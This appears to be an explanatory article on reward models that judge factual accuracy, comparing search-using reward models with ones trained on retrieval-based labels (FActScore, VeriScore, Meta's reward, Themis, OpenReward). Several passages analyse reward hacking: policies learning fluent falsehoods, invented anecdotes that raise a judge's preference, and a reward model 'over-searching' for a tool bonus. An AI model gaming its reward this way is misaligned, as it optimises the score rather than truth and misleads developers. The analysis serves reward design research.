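# Reward models that search for evidence and reward models trained on retrieval-based labels

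## What does a reward model need in order to judge whether an answer is true?

A reward model scores another model's answers. Companies and researchers use these scores to train language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The language model being trained, called the policy, writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and a training algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring answers more likely. The policy tends to learn whatever raises the score, including fluent falsehoods if the reward model scores them well.

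An ordinary reward model can judge an answer using only what it learned in training. There are two main ways to try to fill this gap, so that the score depends on whether the answer is true. The reward model can search reference sources, such as the web, each time it scores an answer, or its developers can train it beforehand on labels that someone else made by searching.

Reward models came into wide use through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes RLHF in three steps. Developers first train a language model that can follow users' questions. They then collect people's preferences between answers and train a reward model on those preferences. Finally, they sample new answers from the language model, rate them with the reward model, and use the ratings to optimize the language model.

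### Learning to score from comparisons

The training data for a reward model usually consist of preference pairs: two answers to one prompt, with a label saying which is better. No answer arrives with a score attached, so the model has to find scores that fit the labels. The usual bridge is the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons in which the probability that people prefer one answer to another depends only on the difference between the two scores. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give the resulting loss, which training then lowers on average over all pairs:

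$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\big)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ the preferred answer, $y_l$ the other answer and $r$ the score. The sigmoid function, $\sigma(d) = 1/(1+e^{-d})$, turns any difference $d$ into a number between 0 and 1.

| Score of preferred answer | Score of other answer | Difference | Predicted chance that people prefer the first | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
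| 3 | 0 | 3 | 95% | 0.05 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 73% | 0.31 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 50% | 0.69 |
| 0 | 1 | −1 | 27% | 1.31 |

The loss is near zero for a pair that the model already ranks correctly by a wide margin. For a pair in the wrong order, the loss grows with the gap between the scores. Because the loss depends only on the difference between scores, adding 100 to every score doesn't change it, so a single score of this kind is not a probability that the answer is true. The formula also has no term for truth, and "better" means whatever the people or programs that made the labels took it to mean.

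Besides guiding training, a reward model can choose among finished answers. In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) described an OpenAI system that answers questions using a text-based web browser. They sampled 64 answers to each question and kept the one with the highest score, a procedure called best-of-n selection. People preferred the selected answers to single answers from the same model 68% of the time. Reinforcement learning against the same reward model did less well, at 58%. The score can also be used to decide when a system should decline to answer. In *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes*, Menick, Trebacz and colleagues (2022) had their system GopherCite reply "I don't know" whenever the best score fell below a threshold. By declining just under a third of the questions in one test set, GopherCite raised the share of good answers among those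 it attempted from 80% to 90%.

### Numbers and written judgements

*RRC* (2026) sorts mainstream reward models into discriminative and generative models. A discriminative reward model is a language model whose last step is replaced with a linear layer, which maps the model's internal representation of the prompt and answer to one number. A generative reward model writes a judgement in words, and the reward is taken from that text.

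Training algorithms need a number, so a verdict in words has to be converted into one. *Reward Auditor* (2025) describes one common way. The model receives instructions, the user's prompt and two answers, A and B, and writes an evaluation that ends in a verdict. The reward for A is the logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the letter "A" as its verdict. A probability of 0.95 gives a reward of about −0.05, and an even split gives about −0.69. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) covers mixed forms, in which the model writes a critique first and then outputs a number.

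Writing out its judgement helps a reward model catch errors that are visible in the text, such as an incorrect sum or a date that contradicts an earlier sentence, but it does not supply facts missing from both the text and the model's weights. *OpenReward* (2025) treats this lack of knowledge as the main limitation of generative reward models on long, complex answers.

### The knowledge problem

Suppose a user asks for a short biography of an obscure nineteenth-century botanist. The policy writes two that are identical except that one gives his birth year as 1841 and the other as 1847. The parish register says 1841. A reward model whose weights contain no information about him has no basis for telling which is correct, so its scores should be nearly equal and its ranking is close to random.

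Real pairs of answers usually differ in style as well. The biography with the false date, 1847, might also have a smoother opening and one more sentence about the botanist's childhood. The reward model can detect those differences but cannot tell which date is right, so it prefers the false biography for its style. The training data should roughly lead one to expect this, since Lambert describes preference tuning as largely a matter of style and of subtle preferences that are hard to quantify. A generative reward model has the same problem. It could write a persuasive paragraph on why 1847 fits the rest of the botanist's career without any evidence for the date.

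*LLM-as-a-Judge & Reward Model* (2024) planted factual errors in Korean answers and tested whether models could pick the correct version. Two reward models with 8 billion parameters each chose correctly 42.59% and 38.89% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, general language models acting as judges, reached 66.67% and 68.52%. The result is suggestive, but I would not conclude from it that the reward models do worse than guessing. All four percentages correspond to whole numbers out of 54, and if the test had only 54 pairs, neither reward model's score is clearly distinguishable from guessing. Testing in Korean may also have hurt models trained mostly on English, and all four models are now old.

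Other tests on different material gave similar results. *RM-Bench* (2024) examined Nemotron-4-340B-Reward, a large reward model that scores correctness and verbosity separately. In maths and code, its correctness scores for right and subtly wrong answers overlapped heavily. *RewardBench 2* (2025) found that natural errors, the kind a policy produces in training, were harder for reward models to catch than errors a language model made on instruction. The benchmark may understate the difficulty, because its labels come from GPT-4o and it excludes the roughly 30% of items on which Claude 3.7 Sonnet disagreed. That exclusion probably removed many obscure facts.

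### Who retrieves, and when

So someone has to look up the botanist. The two designs differ in who does this, when, and what remains afterwards.

A **tool-using reward model** retrieves evidence when it scores an answer. Given the 1847 biography, it searches for the botanist's name, finds a page based on the parish register, compares the dates and lowers the score. It outputs the score and, in many systems, a record of the searches and the evidence. Its weights don't change, so it has to search again for the next answer. The term also covers scoring procedures made of several programs, as long as they serve as the reward. *Tool-Augmented Reward Modeling* (Li, Chai and colleagues, 2023) describes an early example, Themis, which uses a search engine and other tools.

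A **label-trained reward model** retrieves nothing at evaluation time. Before its training, a person or a program searches for the botanist, compares both biographies with the sources and labels the 1841 version as better. This is a retrieval-based label. The reward model trains on many thousands of these labels, using the ranking loss or a similar one. When the policy later writes about a different botanist, the reward model has to score the answer from its weights alone.

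The dividing line is the retrieval and not the architecture. *Agentic Reward Modeling* makes this easy to see.

The factuality checker in *Agentic Reward Modeling* (2025) uses its language model's own knowledge by default, but can be set to query Google instead. Only the Google version is a tool-using reward model. A single checker can also be used in both designs. In *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2026) used a program that splits an answer into claims and checks each by web search. They ran it once to label preference pairs in advance, and in a separate experiment they ran it on every new answer during training.

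In an older arrangement, the policy does the searching. WebGPT's policy browsed the web and collected quotations, and its reward model scored the question, answer and quotations together. GopherCite worked similarly, but its reward model received only the quotation the policy had picked, not the full document, to match what the human raters saw. *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (Glaese, McAleese and colleagues, 2022) applied the method to conversation in Sparrow, which drafts four replies with search results and four without, then shows the user the one its reward models score highest. When Sparrow gave evidence, raters found its answers plausible and supported by the evidence 78% of the time. The weakness of this arrangement is that the policy being judged chooses the evidence. If it quotes a web page that wrongly gives the botanist's birth year as 1847,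 the false biography counts as supported. Nakano and colleagues warned that WebGPT's training procedure rewards references that labellers find convincing, even when these misrepresent the evidence as a whole. Menick and colleagues found no gain in truthfulness with GopherCite on TruthfulQA, a set of questions built around common misconceptions, though WebGPT did beat the GPT-3 models it was built from.

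### How the score reaches the policy

Training can be offline or online. In offline training, developers collect answers once, label or score them, and train the policy on that fixed set. In online training, the policy keeps writing new answers as it changes, and each new answer needs a score. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), on a mathematical language model from DeepSeek, compared an offline and an online version of one simple method. The two performed about equally early in training, but the online version did clearly better later, once the policy's answers had moved away from those of the starting model. The test covered only mathematics.

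Most methods of both kinds include a brake called the KL penalty, after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. The policy does not maximize the reward alone. It maximizes

$$r(x, y) - \beta \log \rho(y)$$

on average, where $\rho(y)$ is the policy's probability of answer $y$ divided by the starting model's probability of the same answer, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the brake. If $\beta$ is 0.1 and the policy has become eight times as likely to write some answer as the starting model was, the penalty on that answer is 0.1 × log 8, or about 0.21. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty: it keeps the policy near the kind of answers on which the reward model is accurate, and it stops the policy from collapsing into a few high-scoring answers. The first reason bears hardest on a label-trained reward model, which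 cannot look up an unfamiliar claim. But Chen and colleagues keep a KL term even though their online reward comes from search.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) is an offline method that does without a separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues showed that the best policy under the KL-penalized objective has an exact formula, and that one can turn the formula round to express the reward through the policy's own probabilities. The reward is then $\beta \log \rho(y)$, with the same ratio $\rho(y)$ as in the penalty, plus a term that is the same for both answers in a pair. That term cancels in the ranking loss, which becomes

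$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta \log \rho(y_w) - \beta \log \rho(y_l)\big)$$

Training on the DPO loss makes the preferred answer more likely relative to the other, compared with the starting model. The labels can come from retrieval as well as from human preferences. Chen and colleagues used their search-based checker to label about 3,700 pairs, then trained one policy on them by DPO, with no searching after the labelling. DPO on such pairs therefore belongs with the label-trained design, except that it trains the policy directly instead of a reward model.

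Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* introduced, is an online method.

For each prompt, the policy writes a group of answers and the reward model scores them. Each answer's advantage is its score minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. For example, if four biographies of the botanist score 0.9, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3, the average is 0.6 and the standard deviation is about 0.22, so the advantages are roughly 1.3, 0.4, −0.4 and −1.3. Training makes the first two more likely and the last two less likely. If the reward model cannot distinguish a right birth year from a wrong one, the year has no systematic effect on the advantages, and biographies become more or less likely based on their style.

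GRPO can also require a reward model to score a very large number of answers. *DeepSeekMath* used a training set of about 144,000 questions and sampled 64 answers from the policy for each question drawn. One full pass through such a set would take about 9.2 million scores, and a tool-using reward model would need evidence for every one, unless it could reuse what it had already found.

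## How are search results turned into a reward score?

Long answers are usually scored against search results with a fixed procedure. A program splits the answer into claims, writes a search query for each and retrieves passages. A verifier then judges each claim, and a formula turns the verdicts into one number. Researchers first built this procedure to measure how factual finished language models were. FActScore (2023) established it for biographies, and SAFE and VeriScore (both 2024) extended it to other kinds of answer. Current rewards either reuse these steps or are designed to avoid their weaknesses.

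Suppose the false biography of the botanist, which gives his birth year as 1847, makes ten claims. The search finds passages that support eight of them, and the page based on the parish register, which contradicts the birth year. It finds nothing on the tenth claim, that he collected ferns as a boy. Depending on the formula, this biography scores anywhere from 0 to 0.9.

### Splitting the answer into claims

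*FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) checks text one "atomic fact" at a time, where an atomic fact is a short sentence that conveys one piece of information. Whole sentences are too coarse, because about 40% of ChatGPT's sentences mixed supported and unsupported information. Using smaller units also means raters don't have to decide whether a sentence is "partly" supported, a label that *OpenFActScore* (2025), an open-source version of the method, describes as subjective. In the automated version of FActScore, a language model splits the text into atomic facts.

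This works well for biographies, where nearly every sentence states something checkable, but other answers contain advice, opinions and comparisons. Wei and colleagues designed SAFE for a wider range of topics. *VERISCORE* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) reports that SAFE reuses FActScore's splitting prompt, then rewrites vague references and drops claims that seem irrelevant. It still extracted "3.2 is a number" as a claim. It also produced four overlapping claims about Longwood House: that it is a place, a Napoleonic museum, one of the best such museums, and one of the best in the world. If the last claim is true, so are the other three, and one fact counts four times.

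VeriScore extracts only verifiable claims, meaning events or states with enough detail about time and place to identify them. The extractor also reads a few neighbouring sentences so that it can replace a pronoun such as "he" with the person's name. According to *VeriFastScore* (2025), FActScore and SAFE try to check everything in an answer, while VeriScore ignores content that no source could confirm or refute. In a comparison by Song and colleagues, raters chose SAFE's list of claims over VeriScore's in only 26 of 360 judgements. The test somewhat favoured VeriScore because it asked raters to pick the list with the least unverifiable content.

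The definition of a claim affects the score. If the biography also called the botanist's drawings "a joy to look at", FActScore or SAFE would probably extract an eleventh claim that no source supports. This harmless remark would lower the share of supported claims from 8/10 to 8/11, or 0.73.

### Finding passages and giving verdicts

To check a claim, FActScore retrieves passages from Wikipedia, puts them before the claim and asks a language model "True or False?" It then compares the model's probabilities for "True" and "False". SAFE and VeriScore search Google instead. VeriScore uses the claim itself as the query, and its verifier reads the titles, links and short snippets of up to ten results.

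Min and colleagues define support relative to a chosen source, and they assume that the source does not contradict itself. That is reasonable for Wikipedia biographies but not for the open web, so VeriScore's definitions allow for disagreement:

- A claim is **supported** if the evidence backs every part of it and contradicts none.
- It is **contradicted** if some evidence contradicts at least one part.
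- It is **inconclusive** if the evidence leaves a part open, or if some results support a part that others contradict.

*ElementCheck* (2026) still gives its verifier almost the same definitions, but adds that a part counts as refuted only if nothing elsewhere in the results supports it.

Complex claims tend to end up inconclusive even when they are true. Song and colleagues give the example of the claim that Chuck Norris's victory at a 1968 karate championship "solidified" his reputation as a martial artist. A search can confirm the victory and the reputation without confirming that the victory strengthened the reputation.

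A verifier can also reach a verdict without relying on the passages. *FARCA* (2026) tests for this by finding the evidence sentences most similar to the claim and measuring how much the verifier's score changes when they are removed. If the score barely changes, the verdict probably rests on the verifier's built-in tendencies, and FARCA gives it less weight. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026) describes a stricter check. Its program accepts "supported" or "refuted" only if the verifier has marked at least one passage as favoring that verdict, with a confidence of 0.6 or more. Otherwise it changes the verdict to "not enough information". Checks like this make wrong verdicts less likely but leave more claims undecided, which the reward formula must then account for.

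### Combining the verdicts

Let $F$ be the number of supported claims and $T$ the total number of claims. FActScore is the factual precision, $F/T$, so the biography scores 8/10, or 0.8. Every claim has equal weight. Precision alone doesn't penalize short answers, so an answer whose only claim is supported scores 1. FActScore excludes refusals to answer from its average.

SAFE introduced a correction for length, called F1@K, which VeriScore adopted:

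$$P = \frac{F}{T}, \qquad R = \min\left(\frac{F}{K}, 1\right), \qquad F_1@K = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

$P$ is the precision. $R$ stands in for recall, the share of the relevant facts that the answer covers, and $K$ is the number of supported claims needed for full marks on $R$. Song and colleagues set $K$ to the median number of claims that the tested models made on the same kind of prompt, which was 26 for biographies. The botanist's biography has an $R$ of 8/26 and an overall score of 0.44. If the median had been 10 claims, the same text would score 0.8. Song and colleagues acknowledge that the formula favours long answers, which users do not always want. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) still uses VeriScore as its main measure, with GPT-5 as the underlying model.

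Averaging over claims has another weakness, which *Baichuan-M3* (2026), a report on a medical language model, calls dilution. Adding ten true but trivial statements to the biography, such as "plants need light", raises precision from 8/10 to 18/20, although the birth year is still wrong. The developers therefore weight claims instead of counting them equally.

### One verdict for the whole answer

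The binary retrieval-augmented reward does away with the claims altogether. Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, define it as

$$r(x, y) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the verifier finds no contradiction between the answer and the passages} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

(Tong Chen, the first author, is not the Xilun Chen who led the Meta work from the previous section.)

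Most of the retrieval takes place before training. For each prompt, the researchers searched Google using a reference response from their dataset and saved up to ten web pages. During training, a program uses BM25, a standard formula that ranks texts by the words they share with a query, to pick the eight chunks of those pages most relevant to the policy's answer. Each chunk is up to 512 tokens (words or pieces of words) long. The verifier, Qwen3-32B, reads the prompt, the whole answer and the eight chunks together and returns 0 or 1. Checking the whole answer at once is much faster than checking each claim separately.

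The botanist's biography scores 0 because its birth year is wrong. It would also score 0 with nine wrong claims, and adding trivial true claims wouldn't raise the score. Once the policy corrects the year, the score rises to 1, even though there is still no evidence for the fern collection. Chen, Asai and colleagues instruct the verifier to give 1 to an answer that goes beyond the passages without contradicting them. An answer of "I don't know" also earns 1. Elsewhere they call an answer correct only if evidence supports all of it, so the reward is looser than their definition of correctness.

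Longer answers are less likely to earn an all-or-nothing reward. If each claim had an independent 5% chance of contradicting the passages, an answer with ten claims would score 1 about 60% of the time, and one with thirty claims about 21% of the time. Verifier errors also change the score more. If the verifier wrongly flags one contradiction in an otherwise sound ten-claim answer, the binary reward falls from 1 to 0, while precision would fall by only 0.1.

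### Meta's three-part reward

Meta's reward in *Learning to Reason for Factuality* keeps the separate claims and adds terms against short and irrelevant answers. Chen and colleagues at Meta obtain $F$ and $T$ from a faster version of VeriScore and compute

$$\mathcal{R} = \frac{F}{T+1} + \lambda \log(1+F) + \mu \cdot \mathbb{1}(\text{the answer beats a reference answer})$$

The last factor is 1 if a language model acting as judge prefers the policy's answer, and 0 if it does not. An answer in the wrong format gets −1 regardless of its content. With $\lambda = 0.01$, $\mu = 0.1$ and a win over the reference, the botanist's biography receives

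$$\frac{8}{11} + 0.01 \times \log 9 + 0.1 \approx 0.727 + 0.022 + 0.1 \approx 0.85$$

using the natural logarithm.

The first term is nearly the precision. The added 1 prevents division by zero when an answer makes no claims, but *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) points out that it also gives answers with more claims a higher reward at the same precision. Eight supported claims out of ten give 0.73, and eighty out of a hundred give 0.79.

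The second term rewards detail. Without it or something similar, a policy can raise its precision by saying very little, since one correct fact is much easier to produce than fifty. The logarithm makes each further fact add less to the reward than the one before. The main model that Meta reports has $\lambda$ set to 0, which lowers the biography's reward to about 0.83. The only direct reward for detail then comes from the first term, which slightly favours longer answers.

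A policy could do well on the first two terms by reciting the same accurate Wikipedia article in reply to every question. The third term is meant to prevent this. The starting model writes its own answer to the prompt, then judges which of the two answers is better, and the policy gains 0.1 if its answer is preferred. That is slightly more than one supported claim is worth in the biography (1/11, or 0.09). If the policy adds an invented anecdote that no source mentions, the first term drops from 8/11 to 8/12, a loss of 0.06. But if the anecdote leads the judge to prefer the biography, the policy gains 0.1, for a net gain of 0.04.

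### When the search finds nothing

The main disagreement between these formulas is about the fern collection. The evidence doesn't support the claim, but it doesn't contradict it either. Precision treats it like the wrong birth year. The alternative is to count only contradictions, as Chen, Asai and colleagues did in one variant of VeriScore, where the score is the share of claims that the evidence does not contradict. The biography then gets 9/10, or 0.9. If $N$ is the number of claims without conclusive evidence, both scores are cases of

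$$\frac{F + wN}{T}$$

with $w = 0$ for precision and $w = 1$ for the contradiction-only score.

The table shows each rule applied to the biography and to some variations on it, assuming that every version beats the reference answer.

| Rule | As written | Birth year corrected | Fern claim deleted | No useful evidence for any claim | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0 | undefined |
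| F1@K, with K = 26 | 0.44 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0 | 0 |
| Contradiction-only | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.89 | 1.00 | undefined |
| Binary | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Meta (λ = 0.01, μ = 0.1) | 0.85 | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.10 | 0 or 0.10 |

Deleting the fern claim raises precision but slightly lowers the contradiction-only score, which counts an uncheckable claim the same as a confirmed one. This is the main argument for counting missing evidence against an answer. If the policy added ten invented details too obscure for any source to mention, the contradiction-only score would rise to 0.95, while precision would fall to 0.4. The binary reward would not change.

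The argument against precision is that most unsupported claims are not known to be false. Song and colleagues had people label 320 claims using Google results. The evidence supported 176 claims, contradicted 9 and was inconclusive for 135. Precision would therefore be 55%, while the contradiction-only score would be 97%. About 94% of the claims that precision marks down had inconclusive evidence, and Song and colleagues say it is hard to tell which of these are hallucinations. Better search would probably settle some of them, since the labellers saw only search results and did not investigate each claim thoroughly.

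Missing evidence counts more strongly against a claim when the source would be likely to mention the fact if it were true. Min and colleagues describe two cases from answers by Perplexity's search-based system. The first answer credited the actress Julia Faye with a role in the 1934 film *Cleopatra*, but neither her Wikipedia page nor the film's page mentions the other. The claim is probably false, because a page about a film usually names its notable cast. The second answer said Zamfir Arbore was on the staff of the newspaper *Românul*. Annotators marked this as unsupported because his page omits it, but the newspaper's page lists him. The claim that a botanist collected ferns as a boy is more like the second case, because a short page about him could easily leave it out.

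Recent fact-checking systems try to avoid the choice by keeping a third verdict. *Does Recursive Knowledge Construction Help Agents Verify Consensus Claims in Science?* (2026) puts the burden of proof on the claim, much as a statistical test keeps the null hypothesis until the evidence is strong enough to reject it. *LLMpedia* (2026) uses a seemingly opposite rule, under which a verifier may call a claim refuted only if the evidence explicitly contradicts it. Without that rule, verifiers treat missing evidence as refutation and label too many claims false. The two policies are compatible, because a system can decline to accept the fern claim without calling it false. But a reward has to turn the third verdict into a number, which again requires choosing $w$.

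Retrieval can also fail for every answer to a prompt. Precision then gives every answer 0, and the binary reward gives every answer 1. GRPO compares answers within a group, so in both cases all the advantages are zero and the reward provides no training signal for that prompt. Partial failure is worse for precision because it lowers the scores of answers about poorly documented facts, which probably steers the policy towards well-documented ones.

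When the search finds nothing, the first two terms of Meta's reward are zero, and each answer gets 0.1 or 0 depending only on whether the judge prefers it to the reference. The training signal for that prompt then doesn't depend on evidence. Meta limits the effect of such prompts by using a version of GRPO that subtracts the group's average reward but does not divide by the standard deviation. If one of four answers wins, its advantage is 0.075 and the others get −0.025. Ordinary GRPO would scale these to about 1.7 and −0.6, as large as the advantages from a real difference in accuracy.

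A search can fail for reasons unrelated to the claim, such as a timeout. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* keeps these failures separate from verdicts of "not enough information". Without this distinction, a precision reward lowers the policy's score because of a network error. Chen, Asai and colleagues discard prompts for which they found fewer than three documents. But they collect the pages before the policy writes its answer, and they acknowledge that the saved pages may not contain everything relevant. If the policy invents a detail that the reference response didn't mention, the saved pages may well contain nothing to contradict it, in which case the answer still scores 1.

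## How does a reward model learn when and what to look up?

The procedures in the previous section follow fixed rules when they search. For the botanist's biography, VeriScore would send one query for each of the ten claims, whether or not the verifier needed search results to judge it, and would not try another if the first found nothing useful. A person checking the same text would probably start with the birth year, try another source if the first page didn't give it, and stop once the year turned out to be wrong. Some reward models search more like this, writing their own queries, reading the results and choosing whether to search again before giving a verdict.

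Ordinary preference pairs don't directly teach a reward model when and what to look up, because the labels record which answer is better but not which searches would have revealed it. Themis learned to search by imitating worked examples. Two years later, OpenReward learned by trial and error, with a bonus for suitable searches when its verdict was correct.

### Themis: imitating worked examples

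Li and colleagues, at Zhejiang University and Baidu, built Themis on Vicuna-7B, a language model with 7 billion parameters. It reads a question and one answer, then works through five stages. It first writes a *thought* about whether it needs a tool and why. For the biography, it might note that the birth year needs checking. The *action* is a call to a tool with its arguments, such as a Wikipedia search for the botanist's name. The *observation* is the tool's result, here a page that gives 1841, which is added to the text. Themis can repeat these three stages several times before it writes a *rationale*, which sums up the evidence and compares it with the answer. Finally, a feed-forward layer turns all of this into a single number, the *reward*. Themis therefore combines the written reasoning of a generative reward model with the numerical scoring layer of a discriminative one.

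The loss has a part for each kind of output:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{RM}} + \alpha\left(\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big(\mathcal{L}_{\text{tool}(t)} + \beta\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{observation}(t)}\big) + \omega\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{rationale}}\right)$$

$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RM}}$ is the usual ranking loss on preference pairs, and $T$ is the number of tool calls. The other terms are language-modelling losses, which train the model to reproduce the worked example token by token. Each token adds the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave it. A token given 90% probability adds about 0.11, and one given 10% adds about 2.3. The full version of Themis sets $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\omega$ to 1. Setting $\alpha$ to 0 leaves an ordinary reward model that never learns to call a tool.

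The worked examples come from TARA, a dataset Li and colleagues made for this purpose. It has 13,604 training examples and 1,469 test examples, each with a question, a good answer and a bad answer. The questions cover seven tools, and some need the calendar and weather tools in sequence.

| Tool | Source of the questions | Training examples |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia search | Natural Questions, a set of real Google queries | 5,399 |
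| Google search | The comparisons collected for WebGPT | 3,932 |
| Translator | MLQA, questions in seven languages | 1,682 |
| Calculator | GSM-8K, school maths problems | 877 |
| Code interpreter | HumanEval and MBPP, programming tasks | 486 |
| Weather | Templates | 476 |
| Calendar, then weather | Templates | 432 |
| Calendar | Templates | 320 |

The two search tools account for more than two-thirds of the training examples. To make a Wikipedia example, Li and colleagues took a question with a known answer and had GPT-4 write a wrong answer that was hard to tell from the right one. A separate GPT-4 agent wrote the thought and the tool call. A person then ran the tool and recorded the result, and another GPT-4 agent wrote the rationale. The researchers also matched the punctuation, spacing and sentence structure of the wrong answers to the right ones, so the reward model couldn't rely on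 formatting.

Li and colleagues then discarded traces that had an invalid format, took more than three steps, returned an error or contained no relevant tool call. Because every remaining trace uses a tool, the dataset can teach a model how to search, but not when searching is unnecessary. They say that a model learns when not to search from additional data without tool calls, and in one experiment they mixed TARA with 50,000 ordinary preference examples.

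Including the observation term in the loss raised average accuracy, even though the tool supplies the observation at evaluation time and the model never has to write one. When Li and colleagues removed the term, the average for a single model trained on all the tools fell from 93.3% to 90.9%. Nearly all of that drop came from questions that chain the calendar and weather tools, where accuracy fell from 99.3% to 73.5%. Accuracy on Wikipedia questions rose slightly. But when they trained a separate model for each tool, removing the term lowered accuracy from 76.1% to 64.5% on Google questions and from 95.1% to 90.5% on Wikipedia questions. Removing the rationale term lowered the average for the model trained on all the tools to 89.3%, again mostly because of the chained questions.

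During training, the number of tool calls Themis made first rose and then fell, while incorrect calls gradually became rarer. It called Google more often than any other tool. The researchers blanked out a random 1% of observations to prepare Themis for tools that fail. Themis ranked answers more accurately on average than the same base model without tools. A test with altered tool results suggested that its scores depend on what the tools return.

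### OpenReward: learning by trial and error

A model trained on worked examples can only be as good at searching as whoever wrote them, which in TARA was GPT-4. *OpenReward* argues that imitating fixed traces generalizes poorly and doesn't capture how each search should depend on the last result. It instead trains Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, another model with about 7 billion parameters, to find its own way of searching. Earlier versions of the paper call the resulting reward model OpenRM.

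OpenReward reads a question and two answers, A and B, and ends with a verdict of "A" or "B" instead of a score. Before its verdict, it alternates between reasoning and searching. Its prompt lists two search tools, one that searches Wikipedia for everyday questions and one that searches scientific papers on arXiv for research questions. The Wikipedia index dates from 2018, so the model can't use it to confirm later events. Some training questions are medical, but the prompt lists no medical search tool.

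Each search result is added to the text the model reads before its next step. For example, when comparing the two biographies of the botanist, the model might search for his name, find only a list of plants he described, and search again for his name with the word "born". The prompt includes instructions to try a different query when a search fails, but to stop after two failed attempts and judge with the information available.

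The reward model is trained with GRPO, as the policy. It judges each pair of answers five times, running separate searches each time. A program compares each verdict with the preference label and rewards the attempt accordingly. GRPO then makes the attempts that scored better than the others more likely. This requires only the preference label, with no examples of good searches. This reward trains the reward model itself, before anyone uses its verdicts to train a chatbot.

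### Why a search earns credit only with a correct verdict

The reward for one attempt is

$$\mathcal{R} = \mathcal{R}_{\text{EM}} + \operatorname{sign}(\mathcal{R}_{\text{EM}}) \cdot \lambda \cdot \mathcal{R}_{\text{tool}}$$

$\mathcal{R}_{\text{EM}}$ is 1 if the verdict matches the label exactly and 0 otherwise. $\mathcal{R}_{\text{tool}}$ is 1 if the model chose a suitable tool and 0 otherwise, and $\lambda$ is 0.5. The sign function is 1 for a correct verdict and 0 for a wrong one, so a wrong verdict gets no reward, even if the model chose a suitable tool.

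The table compares this reward with one that depends only on the verdict and one that removes the gate, so that it gives the tool bonus regardless of the verdict.

| Attempt | Verdict only | OpenReward | Bonus without the gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct verdict, suitable tool | 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Correct verdict, no suitable tool | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Wrong verdict, suitable tool | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Wrong verdict, no suitable tool | 0 | 0 | 0 |

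Giving half a point to a wrong verdict because it followed a search can reinforce the error, even though a correct verdict always earns more, because GRPO compares attempts at the same pair with each other. Suppose the pair is hard and all five attempts choose the false biography, three after a Wikipedia search and two without one. Without the gate, the rewards are 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0 and 0. Their average is 0.3 and their standard deviation about 0.24, so the three attempts that searched get advantages of about +0.8 and the other two about −1.2. Training then makes the three wrong judgements more likely because they included a search. A smaller bonus wouldn't help. Setting $\lambda$ to 0.05 shrinks both the differences between the rewards and their standard deviation tenfold, so the advantages stay the same. With the gate, all five attempts earn 0 and the pair has no effect on training.

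The researchers trained a version with each of these rewards. When the reward depended only on the verdict, the model mostly stopped using its tools and predicted the answer directly, which they call "lazy searching". Its outputs became shorter and its accuracy dropped. When they removed the gate, the model searched too much in both training and later tests. They call this "over-searching" and regard it as a form of reward hacking. Their stated range for the ungated reward, −0.5 to 1.5, doesn't match a tool term of 0 or 1. It would fit if that version subtracted half a point for an unsuitable choice of tool, which would push the model even more strongly to search.

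*OpenReward* also raised $\lambda$ from 0.5 to 1 while keeping the gate. Accuracy fell from 89.6% to 86.9%, but the difference was not statistically significant. The paper's main results give 91.3% for the standard model, so figures from these experiments seem uncertain by a point or two.

When only the verdict is rewarded, a search raises the reward only if it improves the verdict. One likely reason the model searches too little is that searches rarely do this early in training, when it still writes poor queries. An attempt with a useless search then earns the same reward as one with no search, so the model gets little chance to discover that better queries would help. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) reports a similar problem in a model with 0.8 billion parameters that answers questions by searching. The paper compares three rewards, and the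 one given only for an exactly correct answer did worst in every run, even when the measure was exactly correct answers. Rewards with partial credit did better. The paper suggests that partial credit may help by creating more variation within each group for GRPO to learn from, but it doesn't establish this and tests only one model.

The gate solves only part of the problem, because unnecessary searches can still earn the bonus. If all five attempts choose the true biography, and two of them searched, the rewards are 1.5, 1.5, 1, 1 and 1. The attempts that searched get advantages of about +1.2 and the others about −0.8, even though searching made no difference to the verdict. The tool term is never below 0, so an unnecessary call can at worst miss the bonus, although the researchers describe the term as a penalty on such calls. The reward never favors a correct verdict without a search over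 the same verdict with one. The researchers do not claim to have eliminated reward hacking, and they suggest adaptive limits on tool use as future work.

### Pairs written with and without the source

Learning by trial and error requires many pairs of answers with reliable labels, and having people compare long, technical answers is slow and expensive. *OpenReward* therefore generates the pairs automatically. A program picks a document, such as a Wikipedia passage or an arXiv paper, and a strong language model such as DeepSeek-V3 writes a question that the document can answer. The same model answers the question twice, once with the document and once without. The answer written with the document becomes the preferred one.

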